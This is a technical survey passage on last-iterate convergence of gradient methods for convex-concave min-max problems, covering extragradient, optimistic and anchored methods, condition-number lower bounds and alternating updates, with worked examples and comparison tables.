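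The assumption excludes simple functions, such as one that is quadratic for |x| ≤ 1 and continues as a straight line beyond. Its gradient has corners at x = −1 and x = 1, so no finite Λ exists. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, showed that EG does not need the assumption, because its gradient norm never increases. They found the proof with a computer by posing the largest possible increase of |F|² in one EG step as an optimisation problem over all monotone Lipschitz operators, reducing it to a finite problem about matrices, and solving that numerically. The largest increase came out as zero, and the solver's multipliers indicated which inequalities to add up in the proof.

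The result has a short proof by hand. Let a, b and c be the values of F at z_t, at the trial point z'_t, and at z_{t+1}. Then

|a|² − |c|² = |a − b|² − |c − b|² + 2⟨a − c, b⟩.

Since z_t − z_{t+1} = eta·b, monotonicity gives ⟨a − c, b⟩ ≥ 0. Since z_{t+1} − z'_t = eta·(a − b), the Lipschitz condition gives |c − b| ≤ eta·L·|a − b|. Therefore |a|² − |c|² ≥ (1 − eta²L²)·|a − b|², which is nonnegative for eta up to 1/L.

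The last iterate of EG is thus also its best. With eta = 1/(√2·L), the bound of Gorbunov and colleagues becomes

|F(z_T)| ≤ 2LD/√(T + 1).

The earlier theorem gave 60LD/√T at best, so the new one guarantees the same accuracy in about 1/900 as many steps. The argument requires the trial step and the actual step to have the same length. When Gorbunov and colleagues made the actual step shorter than the trial step, their numerical search found operators for which the gradient norm increases.

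Gorbunov and colleagues first tried an easier way to prove the rate for EG. Plain GDA has a 1/√T last-iterate rate if F is cocoercive, meaning that ⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ is at least a positive constant times |F(z) − F(w)|². For f = xy, the inner product is always 0 although F changes, so F is not cocoercive. But EG is GDA applied to the modified operator F(z − eta·F(z)), so if that operator were always cocoercive, the rate for EG would follow immediately. It is cocoercive if F is affine (linear plus a constant), but they constructed smooth monotone problems where it is not.

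The hand proof fails with constraints, because after a projection the move from z_t to z_{t+1} is no longer eta·b. In bilinear games on bounded sets, the gradient norm, the gap and the distance between successive iterates can all increase during a run. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, in *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Learning in Multi-Player Games* (2022), showed that the tangent residual, the part of F that the boundary does not block, never increases along EG, and that a slightly modified version never increases along OGDA. They used this to prove a 1/√T last-iterate rate for both methods on any closed convex set, without the assumption on the derivative of F. They found the proof by computer, searching for a way to write the decrease as a sum of squares.

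### A worst case for EG

No sharper analysis can improve the order 1/√T for EG, and the example xy is enough to show it. Let f = ν·xy with a coupling strength ν between 0 and L. The gradient norm is then ν times the distance to the saddle. EG with step size eta behaves as it would on xy with step size eta·ν, so each step multiplies the squared distance by

1 − (eta·ν)² + (eta·ν)⁴.

For any fixed ν this is a linear rate. But suppose that the number of steps T is known and ν is then chosen as 1/(eta√T). The factor is 1 − 1/T + 1/T², and T such factors multiply to about 1/e. About 61% of the distance D remains, since 1/√e ≈ 0.61, and the gradient norm is

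|F(z_T)| ≈ 0.61·D/(eta√T).

A stronger coupling would let EG converge faster, while a weaker one would make the gradient small everywhere. The table shows both effects for T = 100, eta = 0.5 and L = D = 1.

| Coupling ν | Distance left after 100 steps | Gradient norm after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.010 |

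The worst coupling is 0.2 = 1/(0.5·√100), which matches the formula. For this step size, the upper bound from the previous subsection is 0.23, less than twice the worst-case value.

On the same problem with ν = 0.2, the average of the 101 points z_0, ..., z_100 lies 0.15 from the saddle, compared with 0.61 for the last point. In general, when ν = 1/(eta√T), the average lies at most about 1.6·D/√T from the saddle, so its gradient norm is at most about 1.6·D/(eta·T).

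OGDA's last iterate converges as slowly as EG's. When eta·ν is small, the squared distance is also multiplied by about 1 − (eta·ν)² per iteration in the long run, so the same choice of ν leaves about 61% of the distance.

### What the general lower bound covers

Golowich and colleagues proved that the problem affects every stationary method, meaning a method that applies the same update at every step. On a linear problem F(z) = Az + b, such a method multiplies the error by a fixed polynomial in A, which equals 1 at A = 0. If the polynomial has degree k, there is a bilinear problem with

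|F(z_T)| ≥ LD/(k·√(20T)).

EG has k = 2. Methods that take more trial steps or cycle through a fixed list of step sizes have a larger k, so they can improve the rate by a constant factor but cannot improve its order.

The proof generalises the calculation for EG. On ν·xy, the squared length of the multiplier is at least the square of a real polynomial in ν² that equals 1 at ν = 0. For a convergent method, this polynomial must stay between −1 and 1 for all ν up to L, so its slope in ν² near 0 is at most of order k²/L². When ν is of order L/(k√T), the polynomial is therefore within about 1/T of 1, and its T-th power stays above a positive constant.

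A method can beat this bound if its update changes between iterations. Averaging improves the order, and it falls outside the stationary class because the weight of each new point shrinks over time. However, Golowich and colleagues showed that decreasing the step sizes of EG does not improve the order.

### Anchoring

Anchoring goes back to an iteration that Halpern proposed in 1967 for finding a fixed point of a map S that never increases distances:

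z_{t+1} = z_0/(t + 2) + (1 − 1/(t + 2))·S(z_t).

Each step of Halpern's method applies S and then moves the result a small part of the way back to z_0. On a bilinear problem, one EG step with eta up to 1/L can serve as S, and it is affine. Applying an affine map to an average gives the average of the mapped points, so by induction Halpern's point z_t is exactly the average of z_0, S(z_0), S(S(z_0)) and so on, up to t applications of S. The last iterate of the anchored method is therefore the averaged iterate of EG on bilinear problems, so it converges at the same 1/T rate.

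For the five couplings in the table, the anchored gradient norms after 100 steps are 0.018, 0.019, 0.030, 0.037 and 0.010. The largest is 0.037, whereas EG's largest is 0.12, consistent with anchoring's better guarantee over all problems. Anchoring can be slower on easy problems, however. At ν = 1 its gradient norm is about 600 times EG's, because the pull towards z_0 prevents the fast linear convergence that EG has on a strongly coupled problem.

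The equality with the average holds only for linear F. Yoon and Ryu found an anchored version of EG whose last iterate reaches 1/T on every smooth convex-concave problem:

trial point: z'_t = z_t + (z_0 − z_t)/(t + 2) − eta·F(z_t)
actual step: z_{t+1} = z_t + (z_0 − z_t)/(t + 2) − eta·F(z'_t).

With eta = 1/(8L), they proved that the squared gradient norm is at most 260·L²D²/(t + 1)², so the norm is at most about 16.2·LD/(t + 1). Letting the step size fall slowly from 0.618/L to about 0.437/L reduces the constant for the squared norm from 260 to 27, which bounds the norm by about 5.2·LD/(t + 1).

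The proof for varying steps tracks the quantity

V_t = A_t·|F(z_t)|² + B_t·⟨F(z_t), z_t − z_0⟩,

with A_t = eta_t·(t + 1)(t + 2)/2 and B_t = t + 1. Yoon and Ryu showed that V_t never increases, so it is at most V_0, which is at most eta_0·L²D². By monotonicity, ⟨F(z_t), z_t − z_0⟩ is at least ⟨F(z_t), z* − z_0⟩, which in turn is at least −D·|F(z_t)|. Hence

A_t·|F(z_t)|² − B_t·D·|F(z_t)| ≤ V_0,

and solving this quadratic inequality gives

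|F(z_t)| ≤ B_t·D/A_t + √(V_0/A_t).

Since A_t grows like t² and B_t like t, both terms on the right fall like 1/t.

Yoon and Ryu also proved that no gradient method can guarantee a better order than 1/k. For every k there is a bilinear problem, with at least k + 2 variables for each player, on which any method that moves only along gradients it has already computed still has |F(z_k)| ≥ LD/(k + 1) after k steps. The bound also holds for all deterministic gradient methods if the problem has a few times more variables. Anchored EG computes two gradients per step, and its best guarantee is about ten times the lower bound for the same number of gradients.

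### Anchored GDA and a proof found by an AI system

Anchoring also rescues plain GDA, with one gradient per step and no trial point:

GDA step: q_t = z_t − alpha_t·F(z_t)
pull towards the start: z_{t+1} = q_t + beta_t·(z_0 − z_t).

Ryu, Yuan and Yin introduced this method in 2019 and proved a rate of 1/t^(2−2p) for the squared gradient norm, where p can be any number between 1/2 and 1. The rate comes arbitrarily close to 1/t but never reaches it. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, closed the gap: the squared norm falls like 1/t, and so the norm like 1/√t. An AI system at Google DeepMind that writes formal proofs in the proof-checking language Lean found the result autonomously, and the paper retells the Lean proof in ordinary mathematics. The schedules are

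alpha_t = 1/(L√(t + γ)), beta_t = γ/(t + γ), with γ at least 2.

On xy with γ = 2, 100 of these steps without the anchor would move a point from distance 1 to distance 7 from the saddle point. With the anchor, the distance falls to about 0.2 after 100 steps and about 0.02 after 10,000.

The proof has three steps, and each one uses monotonicity or the Lipschitz condition in a simple way.

**The iterates stay bounded.** Let u_t = z_t − z* and v = z_0 − z*. Expanding the squared length of u_{t+1} produces the term ⟨u_t, F(z_t)⟩, which monotonicity makes nonnegative, so the proof can drop it. Bounding the other terms gives

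|u_{t+1}|² ≤ (1 − beta_t + 1.5·alpha_t²L²)·|u_t|² + (beta_t + 2·beta_t²)·|v|².

Since alpha_t²L² = 1/(t + γ), the first bracket equals 1 − (γ − 1.5)/(t + γ), so the pull of the anchor outweighs the outward drift of GDA. An induction, which works exactly when γ ≥ 2, then shows that |u_t|² ≤ 12D² for all t. Every iterate therefore stays within D' = (√12 + 1)D ≈ 4.5D of the starting point.

**Successive iterates get close.** Let d_t = z_{t+1} − z_t. Subtracting the update rules of two successive steps gives

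d_{t+1} = A·d_t − alpha_{t+1}·(F(z_{t+1}) − F(z_t)) + e_t·(z_0 − z_t),

where A = alpha_{t+1}/alpha_t − beta_{t+1} and e_t is of order 1/t². By monotonicity the change in F has a nonnegative inner product with d_t. The first two terms together therefore have length at most √(A² + alpha_{t+1}²L²)·|d_t|, and the square root is roughly 1 − γ/t. The proof needs only the weaker bound

|d_{t+1}| ≤ (1 − 1.15/(t + 1 + γ))·|d_t| + γD'/(t + γ)².

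To show that |d_t| is at most E/(t + γ) for a constant E, we need each step to shrink the bound by the factor 1 − 1/(t + 1 + γ). The recursion shrinks it slightly more because 1.15 exceeds 1, and the extra 0.15 offsets the last term when E is at least 20γD'.

**A small movement means a small gradient.** Rearranging the update rule gives alpha_t·F(z_t) = beta_t·(z_0 − z_t) − d_t. Dividing by alpha_t and inserting the two earlier bounds yields

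|F(z_t)| ≤ L·(E + γD')/√(t + γ).

This last step also explains why anchored GDA is slower than anchored EG. When the iterates barely move, F(z_t) is about (beta_t/alpha_t)·(z_0 − z_t). Anchored EG keeps its step size fixed while beta_t falls like 1/t, so the ratio beta_t/alpha_t also falls like 1/t. GDA needs alpha_t²L² to be at most about beta_t, because otherwise its outward drift exceeds the pull of the anchor. The ratio is then at least of order L·√beta_t, which falls like 1/√t when beta_t falls like 1/t.

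The constant in the theorem is large. With γ = 2 the bound is about 187·LD/√t, which takes about 35,000 steps to drop below LD, an upper bound on the gradient norm at the start. *A Unifying View of Anchoring via Operator-Side Tikhonov Regularization* (Chen, 2026) gives a shorter proof, with a bound of 24·LD/√(t + 3) for the schedule with γ = 4. Chen reports that the result had appeared in his dissertation before the AI system found it independently. His proof treats the anchor as a regulariser that fades over time, which makes each GDA step a contraction towards a slowly moving target.

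Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, extended the method to constraints by projecting after each step. They divide the displacement from the projection by alpha_t and add the result to F(z_t). With this corrected gradient, the update has the same form as without constraints, so the three steps of the proof need only small changes. The tangent residual of the last iterate is of order LD/√T. Look-ahead steps alone and anchoring alone both give order 1/√T, and combining them gives 1/T, also under constraints.

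### Fewer gradients and automatic step sizes

Anchored EG needs two gradients per step. Since 2021 there have been anchored versions of OGDA that need one and keep the 1/T rate, and Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, made such a method easier to tune:

z'_t = beta_t·z_0 + (1 − beta_t)·z_t − eta·(1 − beta_t)·F(z'_{t−1})
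z_{t+1} = beta_t·z_0 + (1 − beta_t)·z_t − eta·F(z'_t),

with beta_t = 2/(t + 6). The user has to choose only eta. For eta close to 1/(2√3·L), the squared gradient norm is at most about 264·L²D²/(t + 6)². (They also analyse a single-gradient version for noisy gradients, with a slower rate.)

Chen derived anchored forms of EG and OGDA by adding the anchor term to F wherever the original method evaluates F. In his version of EG, the anchor term in the actual step is computed at the trial point, while Yoon and Ryu compute it at z_t. Chen's bound of 128·LD/(t + 31) has a larger constant than theirs, but he also proved that the iterates stay within 2D of the starting point. Because the restricted gap is at most the gradient norm times a distance, these two results give the last iterate a gap of order 1/T, the same order as EG's averaged iterate.

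The table compares guarantees for 1,000 gradient evaluations. The last column is in units of LD, so a value of 1 is no better than the bound at the starting point.

| Method | Source | Gradients per step | Bound on the gradient norm after T steps | After 1,000 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG | Gorbunov and colleagues | 2 | 2·LD/√(T + 1) | 0.089 |
| Anchored GDA | Chen | 1 | 24·LD/√(T + 3) | 0.76 |
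| Anchored EG, constant step | Yoon and Ryu | 2 | 16.2·LD/(T + 1) | 0.032 |
| Anchored EG, varying step | Yoon and Ryu | 2 | 5.2·LD/(T + 1) | 0.010 |
| Anchored OGDA | Sohrabi and colleagues | 1 | 16.3·LD/(T + 6) | 0.016 |
| Lower bound for any gradient method | Yoon and Ryu | 1 | LD/(T + 1) | 0.001 |

For the same number of gradient evaluations, anchored EG with varying steps has the best guarantee, even though it uses two gradients per step and so takes only half as many steps as anchored OGDA. This compares only proven bounds, and a method with a poor constant in its bound may still perform well in practice.

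All of these methods require L, which users often cannot estimate well. Overestimating it makes the steps needlessly short, and underestimating it can make the method diverge. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Shen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2026) removes this requirement for EG with a rule that sets the step size during the run and can raise it again after a bad start. A version that tries a step and shortens it if necessary covers operators that are only locally Lipschitz. In both cases, the tangent residual of the last iterate is o(1/√T).

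The o(1/√T) rate holds for a fixed problem as T grows. It does not contradict the lower bound for EG, which uses a different problem for each T, with a coupling that weakens as T increases. On ν·xy with ν fixed, EG eventually converges linearly, but for small ν this takes so many steps that no bound valid for all ν can reflect the linear rate.

The same distinction applies to *Convergence Analysis of the Restarted Moving-Anchored Extra-Gradient Method* (2026), which replaces the fixed anchor z_0 with one that moves during the run. The method works even where F is not locally Lipschitz. When F is Lipschitz, the iterates converge to a solution at an asymptotic rate of o(1/k), where k is the number of steps. This does not contradict Yoon and Ryu's lower bound of LD/(k + 1), because the number of variables in their hardest problem grows with k.

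## Linear rates from strong convexity and strong concavity

The worst cases for EG and OGDA in the previous section are problems with a very weak pull towards the saddle point. If f curves upwards in x and downwards in y by at least a fixed amount mu everywhere, the pull has a minimum strength, and the last iterate converges linearly even under plain GDA. GDA needs a number of steps proportional to kappa², where kappa = L/mu is the condition number, while EG and OGDA need a number proportional to kappa. When x and y are equally badly conditioned, no gradient method can guarantee a step count that grows more slowly than kappa.

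### From curvature to strong monotonicity

A function f is mu-strongly convex in x if its graph rises above every tangent by at least mu/2 times the squared distance:

f(u, y) ≥ f(x, y) + ⟨gradient of f in x at (x, y), u − x⟩ + (mu/2)·|u − x|².

It is mu-strongly concave in y if −f satisfies the same inequality in y. Take two points z = (x, y) and w = (u, v). Write the inequality for the x-moves from (x, y) to (u, y) and from (u, v) to (x, v), and the version for −f for the y-moves from (x, y) to (x, v) and from (u, v) to (u, y). When we add the four inequalities, all function values cancel and

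⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ mu·|z − w|².

So F is strongly monotone. If the curvature constants mu_x and mu_y differ, mu is the smaller one. The saddle point is unique, because two different zeros of F would make the left side of the inequality 0 and the right side positive.

### The contraction for GDA

With the saddle point z* as the comparison point, the expansion of a GDA step from the regret bound reads

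|z_{t+1} − z*|² = |z_t − z*|² − 2·eta·⟨F(z_t), z_t − z*⟩ + eta²·|F(z_t)|².

Since F(z*) = 0, strong monotonicity bounds the inner product from below by mu·|z_t − z*|², and the Lipschitz condition bounds |F(z_t)| by L·|z_t − z*|. Therefore

|z_{t+1} − z*|² ≤ (1 − 2·eta·mu + eta²L²)·|z_t − z*|².

The factor is below 1 for eta < 2·mu/L², and smallest at eta = mu/L², where it equals 1 − 1/kappa². With constraints, the same bound holds for the projected step, because that step leaves z* fixed and projection never increases the distance between two points.

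The bound is exact for

f(x, y) = (mu/2)·x² + s·xy − (mu/2)·y², with s = √(1 − mu²),

which has L = 1 and kappa = 1/mu. If we again write points as complex numbers, a GDA step multiplies the point by 1 − eta·mu + i·eta·s, whose squared length is exactly 1 − 2·eta·mu + eta². Take mu = 0.01, so kappa = 100. The best step size is 0.01, and each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.9999. Cutting the distance a thousandfold means cutting its square a millionfold, which takes about 138,000 steps. At step size 0.02 the distance stays constant, and at 0.1 it grows.

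### The contraction for EG

Tseng proved linear convergence of EG for strongly monotone problems in 1995. Chen gives a short proof of the following version: for eta up to 1/(4L),

|z_{t+1} − z*| ≤ (1 − eta·mu/2)·|z_t − z*|.

Write z' for the trial point. With z* as the comparison point, the inequality for one EG step from the previous section reads

|z_{t+1} − z*|² ≤ |z_t − z*|² − 2·eta·⟨F(z'), z' − z*⟩ − eta²(1 − eta²L²)·|F(z_t)|².

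The last term is negative or zero, so we can drop it. Strong monotonicity bounds the inner product from below by mu·|z' − z*|². It remains to check that the trial point is not much closer to z* than z_t is:

|z' − z*|² ≥ |z_t − z*|² − 2·eta·⟨F(z_t), z_t − z*⟩ ≥ (1 − 2·eta·L)·|z_t − z*|² ≥ ½·|z_t − z*|².

Together these give |z_{t+1} − z*|² ≤ (1 − eta·mu)·|z_t − z*|², and taking square roots proves the claim.

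The proofs for GDA and EG both contain a term that reduces the squared distance to the solution by a fraction of order eta·mu per step. The GDA proof also has a term eta²·|F(z_t)|² that increases the squared distance, by as much as eta²L² times its current value. To keep this increase smaller than the reduction, GDA must take steps of order mu/L², so its progress per step is of order mu²/L² = 1/kappa². In EG the corresponding term has the opposite sign as long as eta·L ≤ 1, so the step size can be a fixed fraction of 1/L and the progress per step is of order mu/L = 1/kappa.

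For kappa = 100 and eta = 1/(4L), the EG bound on the distance to the saddle point is multiplied by 1 − 1/800 at each step. Reducing the bound by a factor of 1,000 then takes about 5,500 steps, or 11,000 gradient evaluations.

On the example above, EG with this step size needs only about 210 steps, because it also contracts the rotation. EG is slow in directions with little curvature and no coupling. If we add a second, separate pair of variables with f = 0.005·x² − 0.005·y², L and mu do not change, but EG needs about 2,770 steps on the new pair. GDA would do well on the new pair alone, but in the combined problem the rotating pair limits its step size to 0.02, which makes it slow on both pairs.

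OGDA reaches the same order with one gradient per step. Mokhtari and colleagues proved that with eta = 1/(4L), its squared distance after t steps is at most a constant times kappa²·(1 − c/kappa)^t times the initial squared distance, where c > 0 is an unspecified constant. For the proximal point method, the identity given earlier and strong monotonicity together show that each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1/(1 + 2·eta·mu), for any step size. Increasing eta can therefore make convergence arbitrarily fast, but it also makes the equation at each step harder to solve.

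### Why no gradient method beats kappa

A guarantee for a class of problems must hold for every problem in the class, so one hard problem is enough to limit it. Ibrahim, Azizian and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Lower Bounds and Conditioning of Differentiable Games*, constructed such a problem by extending an argument that Nesterov used for ordinary minimisation, in which a method discovers the solution one coordinate at a time, like a row of falling dominoes. In a simple version, x has coordinates a_1, a_2, ..., y has coordinates b_1, b_2, ..., and

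f = (mu/2)·|x|² − (mu/2)·|y|² + (L/2)·(a_1(b_1 − b_2) + a_2(b_2 − b_3) + ...) − a_1.

Start at zero. The gradient in x is nonzero only in a_1. Once a_1 has moved, the gradient in y is nonzero in b_1 and b_2, and only after b_2 has moved does a_2 receive a gradient. Each round of one x-gradient and one y-gradient therefore reaches at most one new coordinate of x. Setting the gradients to zero shows that the solution has a_i proportional to q^i, where

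q + 1/q = 2 + 4/kappa², so q ≈ 1 − 2/kappa.

After k rounds, every coordinate of x beyond the k-th is still zero, so the error in x is at least q^k times its initial value. For kappa = 100, reducing this error by a factor of 1000 takes at least about 345 rounds, however the method combines the gradients.

This argument works only when the problem has more coordinates than there are rounds, so a linear lower bound for arbitrarily long runs requires infinitely many coordinates. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore added a second kind of bound for problems of fixed size. It covers methods whose step on a quadratic problem is a fixed linear combination of the last few iterates, and they derive it from the eigenvalues of that combination.

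Zhang, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *On Lower Iteration Complexity Bounds for the Convex Concave Saddle Point Problems*, separated the sources of difficulty. Let L_x and L_y bound how fast each player's gradient changes with that player's own variable, and let L_xy bound how fast it changes with the opponent's. Their bound on the number of rounds has the order

√(L_x/mu_x + L_xy²/(mu_x·mu_y) + L_y/mu_y) · log(1/ε),

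where ε is the target accuracy. It applies to any method that builds new points from earlier points and gradients, including alternating methods and methods with inner loops, and they also extended it beyond that class. Without coupling, L_xy is 0 and the square root is of order √kappa, which Nesterov's accelerated gradient method achieves for minimisation. With all three Lipschitz constants equal to L and both curvatures equal to mu, the coupling term dominates and the order is kappa. EG and OGDA are then optimal up to a constant.

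### Different condition numbers for x and y

Let kappa_x = L/mu_x and kappa_y = L/mu_y. When one variable has much less curvature than the other, the lower bound, of order √(kappa_x·kappa_y), is well below the bound proved for EG, which uses only the smaller curvature and so scales with the larger of the two condition numbers. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (Lee, Cho and Yun, 2024) showed that a better analysis of EG would not close this gap, because for any constant step sizes, even different ones for x and y, EG needs at least order kappa_x + kappa_y steps on some problem with three variables per player.

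*The First Optimal Algorithm for Smooth and Strongly-Convex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Kovalev and Gasnikov, 2022) gives the first algorithm that matches the lower bound. Earlier algorithms had extra logarithmic factors. The table gives the values of the published orders for kappa_x = 10, kappa_y = 100,000 and a squared distance of 10⁻⁶, with every hidden constant set to 1.

| Algorithm | Order of the gradient count | Value in the example |
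|---|---|---|
| EG and similar methods | max(kappa_x, kappa_y)·log(1/ε) | 1.4 million |
| Alkousa and colleagues, 2019 | min(kappa_x·√kappa_y, kappa_y·√kappa_x)·log²(1/ε) | 0.6 million |
| Lin and colleagues, 2020 | √(kappa_x·kappa_y)·log³(1/ε) | 2.6 million |
| Wang and Li, 2020 | √(kappa_x·kappa_y)·log³(kappa_x·kappa_y)·log(1/ε) | 36 million |
| Kovalev and Gasnikov, 2022 | √(kappa_x·kappa_y)·log(1/ε) | 14,000 |

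The constants could change these numbers considerably, but the logarithms are clearly large enough to cancel the gain from the square root.

Kovalev and Gasnikov first turn the min-max problem into a minimisation problem, where Nesterov's acceleration works. They set aside the curvature term (mu_x/2)·|x|² and, for each y, replace the rest of f by its convex conjugate, which describes a convex function by its slopes. The new objective is strongly convex in the slope variable and y together, and its minimiser gives both x* and y*. Because this objective can have corners where no gradient exists, they accelerate the proximal point method instead of gradient descent. An inner loop solves each proximal step approximately, using an anchored form of EG related to Yoon and Ryu's. This loop only has to make a residual small relative to the length of the current step, so the number of inner steps does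 not depend on ε, which removes the extra logarithms. The guarantee is for the final point.

If x and y interact only through a bilinear term, so that f(x, y) = p(x) + y'Ax − r(y), a simpler algorithm without an inner loop is optimal. Kovalev, Gasnikov and Richtárik (2022), in *Accelerated Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Smooth and Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, apply Nesterov's acceleration to the gradients of p and r, and handle the coupling by extrapolating y along its last move before x responds to it. Their step count matches the finer bound with separate L_x, L_y and L_xy. (The same method can converge linearly when only one of p and r is strongly convex, a case for the next section.)

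### Alternating against simultaneous updates

On f = xy, alternating GDA only replaces simultaneous GDA's outward spiral with a closed cycle, but with curvature the gain is much larger. For the example with L = 1 and curvature mu, each of the two updates in an alternating step shears the plane and multiplies one coordinate by 1 − eta·mu. The full step therefore multiplies areas by (1 − eta·mu)², which doesn't depend on the coupling between the players, whereas a simultaneous step multiplies them by 1 − 2·eta·mu + eta². For step sizes up to 1/2 and small mu, the alternating iterates rotate as they shrink, so in the long run each step multiplies the distance to the saddle point by the square root of the area factor, 1 − eta·mu. With mu = 0.01 and eta = 1/2, alternating GDA takes about 1,400 steps to reduce this distance by a factor of 1,000, compared with about 138,000 for simultaneous GDA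 at its best step size, eta = mu.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved the general version of this calculation in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*. For eta up to 1/(2L), every eigenvalue of the alternating step's Jacobian at the solution has modulus at most 1 − eta·mu. Alternating GDA therefore needs order kappa steps near the solution, compared with order kappa² for simultaneous GDA.

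Away from the solution, the known advantage of alternating GDA over simultaneous GDA is smaller. Lee and colleagues proved that simultaneous GDA needs order kappa_x + kappa_y + kappa_xy² steps from any starting point, where kappa_xy = L_xy/√(mu_x·mu_y), and that constant step sizes cannot improve this. Their upper bound for alternating GDA replaces kappa_xy² with kappa_xy·(√kappa_x + √kappa_y). If all the condition numbers equal kappa, the bound is order kappa^1.5 for alternating GDA and kappa² for simultaneous GDA. They suspect that alternating GDA needs more than order kappa steps on some non-quadratic problem, but have not proved it.

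They also proposed a variant, Alex-GDA, which provably needs only order kappa_x + kappa_y + kappa_xy steps, the same as EG's lower bound, with half of EG's gradients. Each player computes its gradient at a point slightly beyond the opponent's new position. On random quadratic games with 100 variables per player, Lee and colleagues counted the gradients each method needed, averaged over 30 runs:

| Problem | Simultaneous GDA | Alternating GDA | EG | OGDA | Alex-GDA |
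|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kappa = 10, squared distance 10⁻⁸ | 1,974 | 106 | 134 | 133 | 63 |
| kappa = 100, squared distance 10⁻⁴ | 104,221 | 568 | 309 | 281 | 139 |

From the first row to the second, the count for simultaneous GDA rises 53-fold even though the target is looser, while EG's slightly more than doubles. Alternating GDA has a lower count than EG at kappa = 10 but a higher one at kappa = 100.

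Momentum closes the remaining gap for alternating GDA, if it has the unusual sign. Ordinary momentum adds a fraction of the previous move to the current one. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, subtract half of the previous move, which damps the rotation. With alternating updates and eta = 1/(5L), they proved for every starting point that

|z_T − z*|² ≤ 6·(1 − eta·mu)^T·|z_0 − z*|²,

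so the method needs order kappa steps. With simultaneous updates, negative momentum needs at least order kappa^1.5. Shugart and Altschuler also brought plain GDA down to order kappa, using their schedule with occasional backward steps of length h. Each pair of steps multiplies the expected squared distance by at most 1 − h·mu, for h up to 1/(3L).

The next table converts these guarantees into gradient counts for a thousandfold cut in distance at kappa = 100.

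| Method | Starting point | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | any | 138,000 |
| EG | any | 11,000 |
| GDA with negative steps (in expectation) | any | 8,300 |
| Alternating GDA with negative momentum | any | 7,800 |
| Alternating GDA | near the solution | 1,400 |

The order of the last four rows reflects how tight the proofs are at least as much as how fast the methods run.

Like the negative steps, alternating updates require knowing which variables belong to which player. Shugart and Altschuler (2025) showed in *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* that, for unconstrained quadratic problems, the best rate of any gradient method is strictly better for the min-max problem than for the corresponding variational inequality, because a min-max method can exploit the asymmetry between the players.

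### Curvature everywhere or only near the solution

The theorems assume strong convexity, strong concavity and the Lipschitz condition on the whole space, but the proofs for GDA and EG need somewhat less. The GDA proof compares F(z) only with F(z*), and the EG proof also compares it with F at the trial point. Neither method increases the distance to z*, and with eta = 1/(4L) the EG trial point is at most 1.03 times as far from z* as z_t is. The conditions therefore only have to hold on a ball around z* whose radius is slightly larger than the starting distance.

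If the curvature exists only in a smaller region, the linear rate holds once the iterates are inside it, but reaching it can take many steps. Let h be the function from the earlier counterexample to equal and opposite steps, x²/2 for |x| ≤ 1 and |x| − 1/2 beyond, and take f = h(x) − h(y). From (1000, 0) with eta = 1/4, GDA moves by 0.25 per step and needs 3,996 steps to reach x = 1. After that it multiplies x by 0.75 per step, which shrinks x by a factor of 1,000 in about 24 steps. EG also needs 3,996 steps to reach x = 1.

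Coupling can prevent GDA from converging to the saddle. Let f = h(x) + xy − h(y) and keep eta = 1/4. From any point within distance 1 of the saddle, each GDA step multiplies the squared distance by 0.625. Beyond distance 20, every GDA step moves the point further away, because the gradient of h is bounded but the outward drift from the coupling term xy grows with distance. EG converges from every starting point because f is convex-concave everywhere.

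Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a classical theorem to obtain their local rates. If every eigenvalue of the update's derivative at the solution has absolute value at most ρ < 1, then the iterates converge at a linear rate arbitrarily close to ρ from every starting point close enough to the solution. The theorem requires no convexity away from the solution, but it does not give the size of this neighbourhood or guarantee that a run will enter it.

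## Linear rates without strong convexity

EG converges linearly on f = xy, where mu is 0, so a linear rate does not require strong convexity. A weaker property is enough. Write dist(z, Z*) for the distance from z to the nearest saddle point, and suppose that for some c > 0

|F(z)| ≥ c·dist(z, Z*) for every z.

This inequality is an error bound. It lets the user bound the distance, which they cannot compute, by computing the gradient norm. Strong monotonicity implies the inequality with c = mu.

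To get a linear rate from it, take the inequality for one EG step that gave the 1/√T rate, and let the comparison point u be the saddle point nearest to z_t. Monotonicity makes the inner product nonnegative, so we can drop it. Inserting the error bound in the last term gives

dist(z_{t+1}, Z*)² ≤ (1 − eta²(1 − eta²L²)·c²)·dist(z_t, Z*)².

With eta = 1/(√2·L), the factor is 1 − c²/(4L²), so EG needs at most order (L/c)² steps for each additional digit of accuracy. The remaining questions are which problems satisfy an error bound and how large c is.

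### Bilinear problems and the smallest singular value

For f = x'By with a square invertible matrix B, the operator is F(z) = (By, −B'x). Multiplying a vector by B or B' scales its length by a factor of at least s_min, the smallest singular value of B, so |F(z)| ≥ s_min·|z| and the error bound holds with c = s_min. The Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value, s_max.

So s_min plays the role of mu, but the resulting rate is slower. With the singular values 1 and 0.01 from the earlier example, EG needs about 138,000 steps to reduce the distance by a factor of 1,000, even at its best constant step size, which is just below 1. On a strongly monotone problem with L/mu = 100, the bound in the previous section guaranteed the same reduction within about 5,500 steps.

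This difference can be easy to miss in the literature. Mokhtari and colleagues give EG and OGDA a step count of order kappa·log(1/ε) on both strongly convex-concave and bilinear problems, but they define kappa differently for each. For strongly convex-concave problems it is L/mu, while for bilinear ones it is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of B'B, which is (s_max/s_min)². In the example their kappa is 10,000, so a reader who takes it to be 100 will think the rate is faster than it is.

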